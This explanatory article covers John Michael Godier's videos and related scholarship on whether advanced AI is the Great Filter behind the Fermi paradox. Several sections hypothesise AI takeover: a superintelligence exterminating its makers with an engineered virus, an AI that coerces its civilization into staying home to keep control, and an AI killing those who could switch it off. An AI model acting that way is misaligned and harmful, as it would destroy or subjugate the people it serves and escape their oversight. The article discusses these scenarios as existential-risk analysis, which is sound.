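# John Michael Godier's videos on advanced AI as a Great Filter

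## Who is John Michael Godier, and what is the Great Filter?

John Michael Godier (born in the mid-1970s) is an American science fiction author who makes documentary videos about alien life, future technology and the fate of the universe. His novels include *The Salvagers* (2013) and *Supermind* (2017). He narrates video essays on his self-named YouTube channel, which he opened in February 2016. He describes its output as "weekly documentary videos released randomly", according to vidIQ's *John Michael Godier YouTube Channel Stats*. His second channel, Event Horizon, is an interview show with guests such as the physicist Frank Wilczek and the astronomer Avi Loeb. In October 2026 the self-named channel had 494,000 subscribers and Event Horizon had 334,000. In several of his video essays, he asks whether advanced AI, or some technology like it, stops civilizations before they spread through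 the galaxy. The question goes back to the Fermi paradox, a puzzle in astronomy, and to *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay in which the economist Robin Hanson asked what the paradox implies about humanity's future.

### The Fermi paradox and Hart's argument

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. Such civilizations seem likely mostly because there are so many stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, counts about 100 billion stars in our galaxy and about 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe, and many planetary systems are far older than ours.

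The name "Fermi paradox" is misleading. The physicist Enrico Fermi did ask "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but Robert Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reviewed the recollections of the people at the table and found that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that aliens hadn't visited because interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or because technological civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, two years after the astronomer Michael Hart published the argument now usually named after Fermi.

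In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. He argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the galaxy, some would have developed space travel and settled it, as people have settled the Earth. Because none are here, he concluded that none exist.

Most of the paper examines possible ways to avoid that conclusion, beginning with the difficulty of the journey. Hart assumed ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. A one-way trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would take 88 years, and a ship running on hydrogen fusion would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. He considered neither prohibitive, since a crew could sleep through the voyage or raise new generations on board.

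He then worked out how long settlement would take. Suppose a civilization sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out its own. Without pauses, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of light speed and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts before launching the next one, the time roughly doubles, to 1.3 million years. Hart put the age of the galaxy at about 10 billion years, more than seven thousand times as long. Even at one percent of light speed, Bostrom estimates, settlement might take 20 million years, a five-hundredth of the galaxy's age. So if aliens are absent only because they have not had time to arrive, they must have started extremely late.

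Hart's answer to explanations based on behavior matters more for AI. He argued that any such explanation, such as that advanced species prefer contemplation to travel or destroy themselves in nuclear wars, has to hold for every species in the galaxy and at every period of its history. He could believe that one or two civilizations had destroyed themselves, but not that every one of 10,000 had.

Later work has mostly kept Hart's timescale. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) reexamined his replies in light of nearly forty more years of astrophysics and concluded that if any spacefaring civilizations exist, some should plausibly span a galaxy. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping also considers the 650,000-year figure viable and has extended the reasoning to other galaxies.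 In one of his calculations, self-replicating probes traveling at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now with just one source per 240,000 galaxies.

Gray does not think any of this amounts to a paradox. The argument assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, that they would settle Earth, and that the galaxy would stay settled for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions could be false. He adds that radio searches have covered only a small part of the spectrum, so the lack of signals proves little. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) answer critics who say the search has barely begun by arguing that a wave of settlement across the galaxy would be obvious without any dedicated search. That is a fair reply to the point about radio, but it does not address the doubt about interstellar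 travel, which Fermi seems to have shared.

### Hanson's filter

Hanson took the same silence and asked what it implies about probabilities. He laid out a path from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space, and warned that the list was not complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
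5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonization

The argument does not depend on every civilization wanting to expand. Life on Earth has moved into nearly every niche it could reach, and a few individuals who try are enough to spread a species, even if most of its members would rather stay at home. Hanson also expected large-scale settlement to be visible, because colonists would rearrange asteroids and surround stars with energy collectors. But astronomers explain the stars and galaxies they see with ordinary, lifeless physics.

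Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step happened, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how humanity's descendants could reach the stars within a million years. If all these accounts were right, we would expect to see a sky full of civilizations. The sky looks empty, so at least one account must be wrong, and at least one step must be much less likely than it appears. Hanson calls whatever makes the whole passage so improbable the Great Filter.

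The position of the improbable step matters greatly to humanity, because the easier the past steps were, the harder the remaining ones must be. An early filter is a step humanity has already passed, such as the origin of complex life. A late filter lies between humanity's present stage and expansion through space.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a billion planets start out with suitable conditions and none has produced an expanding civilization. The chance of passing every step must then be about one in a billion or less. If it were one in a hundred million, we would expect ten such civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 22,000. Now suppose a million of these planets reach humanity's present stage. The early steps have let through one planet in a thousand, so the remaining steps must stop nearly all of the million, and a civilization like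 ours has at best about a one-in-a-million chance of expanding. If only one planet gets this far, the early steps are enough to explain why there are no expanding civilizations. A late filter could still exist, but the absence of such civilizations would not be evidence for it.

Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lies in biology, in the steps that people understand least. Earth's history is less help in finding the hard steps than one might hope, which he illustrated with an example about locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The attempt almost always fails. When it succeeds, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the last two take 0.24 hours each. The hundred-hour lock takes no longer than the ten-hour one because only successful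 attempts are counted.

Humanity's history is a lucky run of this kind. Wilman and colleagues suggest that the origin of life may be an unlikely place for the filter, because life appeared quite soon after Earth had oceans. Hanson's model weakens that inference. He estimated that a hard step on Earth would typically have taken about 0.3 billion years, however improbable it was. So even if life's origin was a hard step, a gap of a few hundred million years before the first life is about what the model predicts.

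He also showed how the total could be large enough. His example has nine hard biological steps, each with an expected time of 30 billion years and so about a one percent chance of being completed in 0.3 billion years. It also assumes a one percent chance that a star system is suitable and a one percent chance that a civilization avoids destroying itself. Wilman and colleagues multiply the eleven factors and get 10⁻²², or one success in ten thousand billion billion attempts, which is roughly one per star in the observable universe. Hanson said he divided the odds evenly only for convenience. Although this account is largely biological, it still allows for 99 percent of civilizations to fail at about humanity's stage.

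Godier's opinion also fits most easily with an early filter. After a 2019 debate with Fraser Cain, the publisher of Universe Today, he wrote that he merely believes intelligent life is "so rare that we'll never see it", according to Universe Today's *Fraser and John Michael Godier Debate the Fermi Paradox*.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

If the danger depends on where the filter lies, discoveries about simple life elsewhere are evidence about humanity's future. For this reason, Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. If a probe found microbes there that arose independently of life on Earth, two separate origins in one solar system would suggest that life begins easily and has begun millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life would then be a poor candidate for the filter. Something must still explain why we see no other civilizations, so the later steps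 would become more likely candidates, including those that humanity has yet to face.

The more complex the life the probe finds, the worse the news would be. Microbes would leave several early steps in evolution as candidates for the Great Filter. One of the best candidates is the move from simple cells to complex cells with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years on Earth and, as far as anyone knows, happened once. Fossils of multi-celled organisms would rule out more of these early steps. The remains of a vertebrate-like animal would leave very few, and Bostrom thought that discovery would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

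The existence of life on Earth does not show how common life is, because of what Bostrom calls an observation selection effect. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life arose, whether that happens on every second planet or on one in a trillion. Our existence does not guarantee that life also arose independently on a nearby planet, so finding that it did would be evidence that life is common.

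The argument depends on the two origins of life being independent. Hanson had made a similar argument ten years earlier about a 1996 claim of traces of single-celled life from Mars, and he noted that if life had traveled from one planet to the other, the discovery would be little evidence of how easily life begins.

### Why AI is a candidate for a late filter

Bostrom suggested that a plausible late filter would be a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations eventually invent and that almost always leads to permanent disaster. An asteroid would not be enough, because it might end one civilization while others escaped, and a single survivor could go on to fill the galaxy. A collapse that sets a society back a thousand years would not be enough either, because there has been plenty of time to recover.

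Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Both ideas suggest how AI might meet Bostrom's conditions. Any civilization that can build starships will probably have built computers first, and may have strong reasons to keep making them more capable. If it loses control of machines that have surpassed it, it may not get a second chance. Wilman and colleagues also cite the astronomer Michael Garrett, who argues that ASI is likely to arrive before a civilization has settled a second planet, when one disaster can still destroy all of it.

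It is much harder to show that the disaster would be nearly universal. Bostrom lists superintelligence with destructive goals beside nuclear war, engineered pathogens and several other dangers, without claiming that it meets both conditions. Hart's objection to nuclear war as an explanation applies here too, since a few civilizations that handled AI safely, or chose not to build it, could fill the galaxy. Hanson and Bostrom also describe machine intelligence as a means of expansion. Hanson thought that tiny self-reproducing spacecraft with artificial or uploaded minds might be possible within a few centuries, and Bostrom considered self-copying probes controlled by AI much more likely colonists than crews of living beings.

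## How do Godier's videos present AI among the possible filters?

Godier treats AI as one possible filter among many. He has made an episode about the technological singularity, another about an AI that keeps its makers from leaving home, and a third in which runaway AI is one of four possible outcomes of transhumanism, the use of technology to change human bodies and minds beyond their natural limits. In another episode, he applies one of Bostrom's ideas, about dangerous inventions in general, to the Fermi paradox. He usually calls an episode an "exploration" of a possibility, and he has made others in the same form about chemistry and nanotechnology.

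### The singularity episode

In *Does an inevitable A.I. Singularity explain the Fermi Paradox?*, Godier looks at what a technological singularity might mean for astrobiology and the Fermi paradox, according to an undated notice of the same title in the online science fiction magazine SFcrowsnest. The word "inevitable" matters because a singularity could stop nearly every civilization only if nearly every civilization reached one, which is the first of Bostrom's two conditions for a late filter.

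The rest of the notice is SFcrowsnest's own commentary. The magazine suggests that civilizations might pass through a singularity, give up their bodies and live on as purely digital beings, "leaving no trace of their existence behind". It calls this just one plausible explanation and adds that the singularity may never happen.

Unlike the scenario in which an AI destroys its makers, this one doesn't require anyone to die. Digital beings would still need computers, which need materials and power. A growing digital population would need more of both and might go to other stars to get them. So the idea explains the silence only if digital civilizations also stop growing or hide their machines, and the notice gives no reason why they would. Every member of the species would also have to make the change, because a few who kept their bodies and their interest in travel could settle the galaxy without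 the others.

### An AI that keeps its makers at home

"The Missing Aliens AI Suppression Hypothesis" gives a more specific mechanism. In his description of the episode, Godier asks whether an AI "convinces or compels" the civilization that developed it not to attempt interstellar travel, "for its own reasons and motives". The description was reposted on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

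Persuasion would be less reliable than force. The AI would have to persuade everyone who could launch a ship, because a few holdouts are enough for Hanson's argument to hold. To use force, it would need control of the shipyards and launch sites, but not anyone's agreement.

Godier does not specify the AI's motives in his description, but many different AIs might want to stay in control. An AI on the home planet would wait 40 years for an answer from a colony 20 light-years away, and in that time the colonists could build a rival. An AI that wanted to stay in control might therefore prefer that nobody left, whatever its other goals were.

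Hart demanded that a behavior hold for every species and at every period, and this would meet the second condition. Public opinion changes, so a ban on space travel that depended on it would probably not last a million years. A machine that held power and kept its goals fixed might enforce one for that long. But the hypothesis gives no reason for every civilization's AI to make the same decision, and the AI would also have to stay home itself.

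The hypothesis explains the absence of visitors better than the absence of signals. A civilization confined to one planetary system could still send radio messages or surround its star with energy collectors. If many such civilizations existed, astronomers might hope to find some eventually.

### The vulnerable world

Around spring 2023, Godier made the video "Fermi Paradox: The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". His one-line description, which also appears on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, calls the hypothesis a "solution to the Fermi Paradox". The hypothesis comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

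Bostrom pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to un-invent something. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than careful policy.

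His main example was a nuclear bomb that was easy to make. A real one needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few groups other than governments can obtain. If physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could release nuclear energy by running an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, cities could hardly have survived for long. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would have done it.

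The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no world authority can solve the hardest problems of cooperation between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

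A world can be vulnerable in several ways. The easy bomb would let individuals cause mass destruction. Another kind of technology might give powerful states a reason to strike first, because whoever waited would lose. A third might give millions of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to a catastrophe, as burning coal and oil might have done in a climate more sensitive than ours. The last kind has a danger that its inventors do not foresee. For instance, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, expected about six megatons and got fifteen because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

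A race to build superintelligence could combine two of these. Each developer might gain by moving first, and none might recognize the danger until the system was running. However, the hypothesis covers technology in general, and an engineered virus would fit it equally well.

An easily made weapon can become a filter because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. If it is possible on Earth, it is possible on every other planet, and any civilization that explores widely enough will probably find it. That is a much better reason to expect the same outcome everywhere than civilizations' supposed preference for contemplation over travel.

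In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022), the security technologist Bruce Schneier reached a similar idea through a different argument. He argued that methods of attack develop faster than defenses, so that at some level of technology a small group will be able to destroy the species. He added, "And if they can, sooner or later they will." He called the person responsible "the six-sigma guy", someone six standard deviations from the average. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion lies that far above it, or about eight people alive today. He thought this might explain the Fermi paradox.

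How strong a filter this would be depends on timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once such a weapon exists there is a one percent chance each year that someone ends civilization with it. About 13 percent of civilizations would then last 200 years, long enough for a ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light to reach a star 20 light-years away. The share of survivors would take almost 1,400 years to fall to one in a million, or about 130 years if the yearly risk were ten percent. For the filter to be strong, the disaster therefore has to come well before a civilization's first self-sufficient colonies, or the civilization has to delay settlement for a very long time.

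Bostrom's hypothesis is also weaker than a Great Filter. He counted the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation, and a civilization could recover from that. In *Where Are They?*, he had dismissed setbacks of a thousand years as candidates for the filter. To be the filter, a black ball would have to be much worse than his definition requires. A civilization might also survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, and Bostrom discussed much stronger global governance and surveillance thorough enough to stop a lone attacker. If even a small fraction of civilizations managed this, they could settle the galaxy. Some aliens might never have been in the condition, because its third part assumes a human range of motives. A species without individuals who want to destroy it would have less to fear from a bomb that was easy to make.

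This idea connects to the suppression episode. An AI that watched everyone and controlled everything could take a civilization out of the semi-anarchic condition. If the same AI forbade its makers to leave, they would escape the black ball in the way Bostrom's hypothesis allows, but they would still never reach the stars. Godier does not mention this combination in his description of either episode.

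### Four futures for transhumanism

Godier released "Is Transhumanism the Great Filter?" on June 1, 2026. A summary of the video lists four possible futures: AI escapes human control, people merge with machines, people reject the technology, or people engineer themselves into separate species. The summary presents the last of these, rather than runaway AI, as the most alarming.

The four futures might each lead to silence in a different way. Runaway AI is the most direct, since it could kill its makers or permanently take control of their decisions. People who fused with machines would still exist, and might be better suited to space than their ancestors because they could need less food, air and radiation protection. Fusion would be a filter only if they also lost the wish or the ability to expand.

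A society that rejected AI might avoid its dangers but give up tools it needed for interstellar flight. This is the gentlest of the four explanations, but like others based on choice, it works only if the rejection lasts. A society that turned against advanced technology for 10,000 years and then changed its mind would still have plenty of time to settle the galaxy.

Engineered speciation would mean that groups of people altered their descendants until the groups could no longer interbreed. This is alarming for humanity because the branches might have very different abilities and little reason to treat one another as equals. To explain the silence, speciation would also have to lead to something that stopped every branch, such as a war that none of them survived. Otherwise, several descendant species would give a civilization several chances to expand, and only one would need to succeed.

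Godier borrows Hanson's term for the title of this episode and Bostrom's for the title of the vulnerable-world episode. He names neither of them in his descriptions of the vulnerable-world, suppression, nanotechnology and phosphorus episodes.

### Filters that do not depend on AI

Godier's debate with Fraser Cain gives a better idea of how he ranks the alternatives. The science communicator Skylias moderated it on Event Horizon at the end of June 2019, and Universe Today released it as a 38-minute podcast, *Fermi Paradox* (2019). Godier said he knew of 75 proposed solutions to the paradox. He found one of them appealing, the gap between simple and complex life. Life on Earth remained single-celled for more than three billion years. If the step to complex life is very hard, the universe could be "teeming with life", as he put it, while intelligence arises only occasionally and civilizations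 never meet.

Cain replied that the filter might instead be "in our future", according to Universe Today. He seems to have offered this as an alternative, not as his own conclusion, because Godier said afterwards that Cain thinks intelligent life probably doesn't exist elsewhere. Godier said it "wasn't much of a debate". Both men thought we are unlikely to find anyone, and neither's stated position depends on a future disaster for humanity.

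The debate also covered dangers that civilizations might meet as they spread. Godier tentatively raised one from astrovirology, the study of viruses beyond Earth. If a planet like Mars once had life and then became hostile to it, viruses might outlast their hosts and lose their specialization until they could infect anything. Explorers could carry one home and start an epidemic that killed everyone. Cain called such worlds "planet bombs". This seems unlikely to stop every civilization. Viruses reproduce using the machinery of their host's cells, so an alien virus would work in people only if their cells were similar enough to those of its earlier hosts, and explorers who never came home could not infect their home planet.

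Another possibility is that an older species, or the machines it left behind, destroys younger ones. Science fiction writers call such machines berserker probes. Unlike an AI that turns on its own makers, they would not require the same accident on every planet, because probes built by one civilization could destroy all the others. But they would have to be thorough, and they have not destroyed us.

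Godier and Cain also pointed out that humanity has held itself back without AI. According to Universe Today, they contrasted the slow development of new spacecraft with the trillions spent on nuclear missiles and other weapons. Such neglect would keep a civilization at home, as the AI in the suppression hypothesis would, but only while its governments had other priorities.

Universe Today listed four unresolved issues after the debate, and two apply directly to AI. One is Hart's point that a filter has to work every time. The other is that if humans can foresee a danger, other intelligent species can too, and with enough commitment they should find a way to avoid it. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because foresight helps only if people can act on it together. In a race, every developer may understand the danger and still build the AI for fear that a less careful rival will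 build it first.

Godier had already made one video about the scarcity of phosphorus as a solution to the Fermi paradox when he extended the idea in "Alien Life and The Phosphorus Conveyor Problem". In his description, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Fermi Paradox* (2024) reposted on March 31 of that year, he called it "far worse of a problem than we thought". Cells use phosphorus in DNA, in their membranes and in ATP, the molecule that carries energy within them, so life of the kind we know cannot begin without a usable supply. A shortage would act as a filter before anyone existed to foresee it or make a choice, so it would not depend on every civilization behaving alike. Some planets, including Earth, have enough phosphorus, so a shortage would probably reduce the number of living worlds without eliminating them. Other improbable steps would also be needed to explain the paradox.

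Nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, offers another explanation for the silence. In "All Alien Civilizations Become Nanotechnological", also from about spring 2023, Godier considers whether even a very advanced nanotechnological civilization might produce no technosignature, meaning no trace of technology that astronomers could detect across interstellar distances. He suggests in the description that this would solve the paradox if every civilization converted to such an existence. The explanation requires all of them to convert, because a single civilization that kept building on a large scale could still be visible. It would not be a Great Filter in the strict sense, because nanotechnological civilizations could be common and successful without our noticing them.

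Godier's view that intelligent life exists but is too rare to see also fits an argument he put to Cain before the debate. The most distant regions whose light has reached us are now about 46 billion light-years away, and space may go on forever beyond them. In an infinite universe, anything with even a tiny chance of happening on a given planet should happen somewhere, so there would be other civilizations, and even exact copies of Earth. Cain had no counterargument. If Godier is right, an early filter could be severe enough to leave us alone in the observable universe, with infinitely many civilizations still existing outside it.

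## Would a superintelligence that destroyed its makers leave the galaxy silent?

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) makes the fullest scholarly case for AI as the Great Filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Mark Bailey (2023) had put the same question to the intelligence community in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* Garrett assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way, and that each develops AI, and later artificial superintelligence, early in its technical history.

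### The race between AI and space settlement

Garrett describes two ways for such a civilization to die. In the first, which needs no superintelligence, rival groups build AI into their weapons, conflicts escalate faster than anyone intended, and the result could be a nuclear war that destroys people and machines together. In the second, an ASI no longer needs its makers after the singularity. It might consider them a drain on energy and space and remove them, for example by releasing an engineered virus. He doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because he thinks an AI would gain little from a slow and fragile biological partner.

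Settling other planets would reduce both dangers. If an AI destroyed one settlement, the others could survive and learn from the mistake. But AI depends mostly on computation, which improves quickly, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the health of its crews. The singularity might come within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement away from Earth may take many decades or even centuries. Garrett expects the same order on other planets.

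From this timing, he infers that a technical civilization typically lasts 100 to 200 years. He then uses the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

R is the average rate at which the galaxy forms stars, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of planets per system where life could arise. fl is the fraction of those planets where life does arise, fi is the fraction of planets with life where intelligence follows, and ft is the fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce an advanced technical civilization. L is the number of years a civilization transmits. Garrett takes 0.1 for the product of the first three terms and an optimistic 0.1 for the product of the next three. So N is about 0.01 × L, and a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives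 one or two civilizations in the galaxy.

Radio telescopes, which observe a small patch of sky at a time, would probably miss so few civilizations. The calculation is consistent with the silence, but it doesn't test the claim about AI. Garrett mentions that biologists suggest far smaller values for the fractions that involve life. If the product of those fractions were one in a million instead of one in ten, the calculation would give only 0.1 civilizations even if each lasted a million years.

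His figures also create a difficulty, because the 0.01 means one new civilization per century, or 100 million over ten billion years. A short lifetime explains why few are transmitting now, but it does not reduce the number that have ever existed, and any of them could have left machines behind. Garrett thinks a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. Because astronomers see no such civilizations, he takes them to be extremely rare or nonexistent, and he suggests that the disaster destroys the makers and the machines alike. He is then inferring the machines' death from the same silence it is supposed to explain.

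### The objection that we would see the machines

Gregory Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, argues that an AI able to destroy its makers could also expand. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals are bad for human flourishing. Lewis first posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He was developing Hanson's remark about possible future disasters that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

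An AI that outlives its makers and spreads through space is itself an expanding civilization in Hanson's sense, so its absence needs explaining as much as the absence of living colonists. If many civilizations reached our stage and most of them built such an AI, we would expect to see machines spreading across the universe, or we would not be here to look. So the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should think that an expanding AI is the main danger. One reader replied that this had always been the standard view around the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk organization. A contributor to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, concluded that a late filter would more likely consist of dangers that come before AI.

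If many civilizations built AIs that destroyed them, the galaxy would probably be silent only if each AI had a very small chance of spreading visibly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 1,000 such AIs, each with an independent one percent chance of spreading visibly. The chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. For silence to be at least as likely as not, each AI's chance of spreading visibly must be below about 0.07 percent. For the 100 million civilizations that follow from Garrett's figures, it must be below about seven in a billion.

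This depends heavily on the chances being independent. If one fact about technology or rational behavior stopped every AI, the number of civilizations would not matter. Even a ten percent chance that such a cause exists would raise the chance of silence from one in 23,000 to about one in ten. The AI explanation therefore requires a cause that stops nearly every AI.

### An AI that dies with its makers

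Nuclear war is the clearest way a civilization and its AI could both be destroyed. Military AI that cannot yet run power stations or make its own chips would fail along with the people who do. No machines would be left to spread, but a superintelligence would not have caused the extinction. Hart's objection to war as an explanation would also still apply, because AI might make escalation faster and more common without making it happen everywhere.

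An ASI would be harder to kill than its makers, since an engineered virus would leave its computers intact. Those computers would still need power and repairs, so an AI that attacked too early might shut down soon after its makers died. A capable planner would foresee this and wait until robots could do the work. For such shutdowns to explain the silence, nearly every AI would have to be clever enough to exterminate a civilization yet fail to plan for its own upkeep.

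Even the death of every human might not leave the galaxy silent. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that other apes would remain, and that if all the land animals died there would still be dolphins. Over the next billion years, one of these lineages might produce another technological species. He also found it hard to imagine that killing 99 percent of humanity would delay expansion by more than a million years, which is a short time in the history of the galaxy.

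### An AI with no wish to expand

In the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that machines may overtake humans within one or two centuries and then continue for billions of years, perhaps in deep space, where they would need neither liquid water nor air. Natural selection favored survival and competition among living things, but Rees and Livio expect machines to evolve without it, so machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

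That may be true of some machines, but it would have to be true of nearly all of them to act as a filter. Natural selection could return as soon as machines made imperfect copies of themselves, because those more inclined to copy themselves would become more common. Rees and Livio also say that we will be unable to understand the motives of such beings, which leaves little basis for predicting that they would all stay at home.

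Their machines also succeed their makers without necessarily killing them. An AI that destroyed a civilization for its energy and materials would probably try to take those of the next star too. Some goals wouldn't lead an AI to expand this way. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested an AI that only stimulates its own reward signal and has no use for distant resources. It might kill the people who could switch it off but never spread to other stars.

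Even an AI like that has a reason to send something out, according to an argument by Sergey Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He was answering Sergey Popov, who had proposed that civilizations will hand their strategic decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would reject galactic expansion if the motives for it were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige, but he thinks that many rational minds would still want backups, because one catastrophe can destroy everything kept in one place. He writes the condition for making them as

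pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end or reset a civilization without backups, V is the value the civilization places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups would use. That share is tiny. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one percent of light speed has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. At one launch a year, a civilization would take 10,000 years to launch a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years.

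The inequality leaves out the risk that a distant copy would become a rival. Fear of rivals might also lead the AI in Godier's suppression episode to keep its makers at home. But Ivliev's argument doesn't require every AI to value backups. A small minority that did could seed a large part of the galaxy within millions of years, so it is still a strong assumption that every AI would refuse to send copies.

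### Expansion that nobody can see

The machines may also have spread without astronomers noticing. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes simulations based on the Drake equation in which AI dominates the Milky Way in most cases and the universe in virtually all of them. On this view, AI would spread far faster than the species that made it. It would probably see unrelated biological life as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it.

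But an AI that ignored us could still be visible. Machines that used much of a galaxy's starlight would give off waste heat, and Ivliev notes that the Ĝ survey found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by such a civilization. He expects quieter expansion, with small probes that hibernate for long periods, transmit rarely and limit their own copying. Telescopes light-years away could easily miss them.

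Even so, Ivliev finds it simpler to suppose that no old wave of expansion ever reached us than that hidden machines fully explain the silence. Hidden machines would be a full explanation only if every old civilization's probes stayed below our detection limits and avoided using resources on a large scale. He therefore places the filter before "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", his term for the stage at which AI can run, repair and extend a civilization's industry away from its home planet. This conclusion relies partly on the lack of alien artifacts nearby, and he concedes that searches for them remain underdeveloped. Astronomers could easily have overlooked a dead ten-kilogram probe on an asteroid.

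A lethal AI could still be part of Ivliev's filter if it destroyed its makers before machines could maintain themselves off the planet. He tentatively estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that stage. He cites SpaceX as evidence that companies are pursuing some of the necessary technology. SpaceX unveiled a data-center satellite in June 2026 and plans as many as a million of them. Computers in orbit might survive a disaster on the ground, but not for long if they still depended on factories there.

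Fast expansion could also be invisible. Some commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined machines that travel at 99.9 percent of light speed. Observers 100,000 light-years away would see them coming only about 100 years before they arrived, compared with 900,000 years for machines at a tenth of light speed. Anyone still able to look at the sky must live where the machines have not yet arrived, and so would usually see nothing. Another commenter replied that if such waves of expansion were common, they would have taken most of the available planets early, so most civilizations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier in the universe's history. The galaxy is billions of years older than Earth, so it is surprising that nobody took our planet.

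Neither quiet nor fast expansion would make AI a Great Filter, because machines that have settled a galaxy have already passed the filter, even if no one can see them. Quiet expansion would also be odd for an AI that killed its makers for their resources, since it would have to become restrained as soon as it began to expand.

### Why Hanson does not count replacement by AI as a filter

Hanson has described AIs as humanity's descendants since at least 2023, when he published the essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* in Quillette. In 2024, he talked with the writer Robert Wright for NonZero Newsletter about AIs as offspring rather than adversaries. He told Info-Tech that he expects more capable AIs to eventually dominate the world, much as farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers.

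Hanson's argument about the filter does not depend on finding comfort in the idea of AI descendants, because a distant astronomer would see the same altered galaxy whether people or machines had altered it. In the Info-Tech interview, he admitted that it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans, but said this would not be the Great Filter if the AI went on to make the galaxy look different.

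Hanson guesses that the most likely late filter is a stable world system that blocks further expansion. In this future, humanity's descendants form a world government and a shared culture, agree on what to forbid, and remain competent enough to enforce the rules. He has come to find this more plausible over the past decade and calls it his biggest worry about the future. Unlike a war, such a system could keep a civilization at home indefinitely without killing anyone. But it would also have to arise in nearly every civilization before any colony escaped its control.

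### Whether the silence needs explaining

An AI filter helps explain the galaxy's silence only if there were many civilizations for it to stop. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that nobody knows enough to be confident that there were. They object to calculations like Garrett's that use a single number for each unknown in the Drake equation, because this ignores the possibility that one or more of the unknowns are extremely small.

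"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with nine factors whose product is the chance of a civilization at each star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. The chance that it has none is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time.

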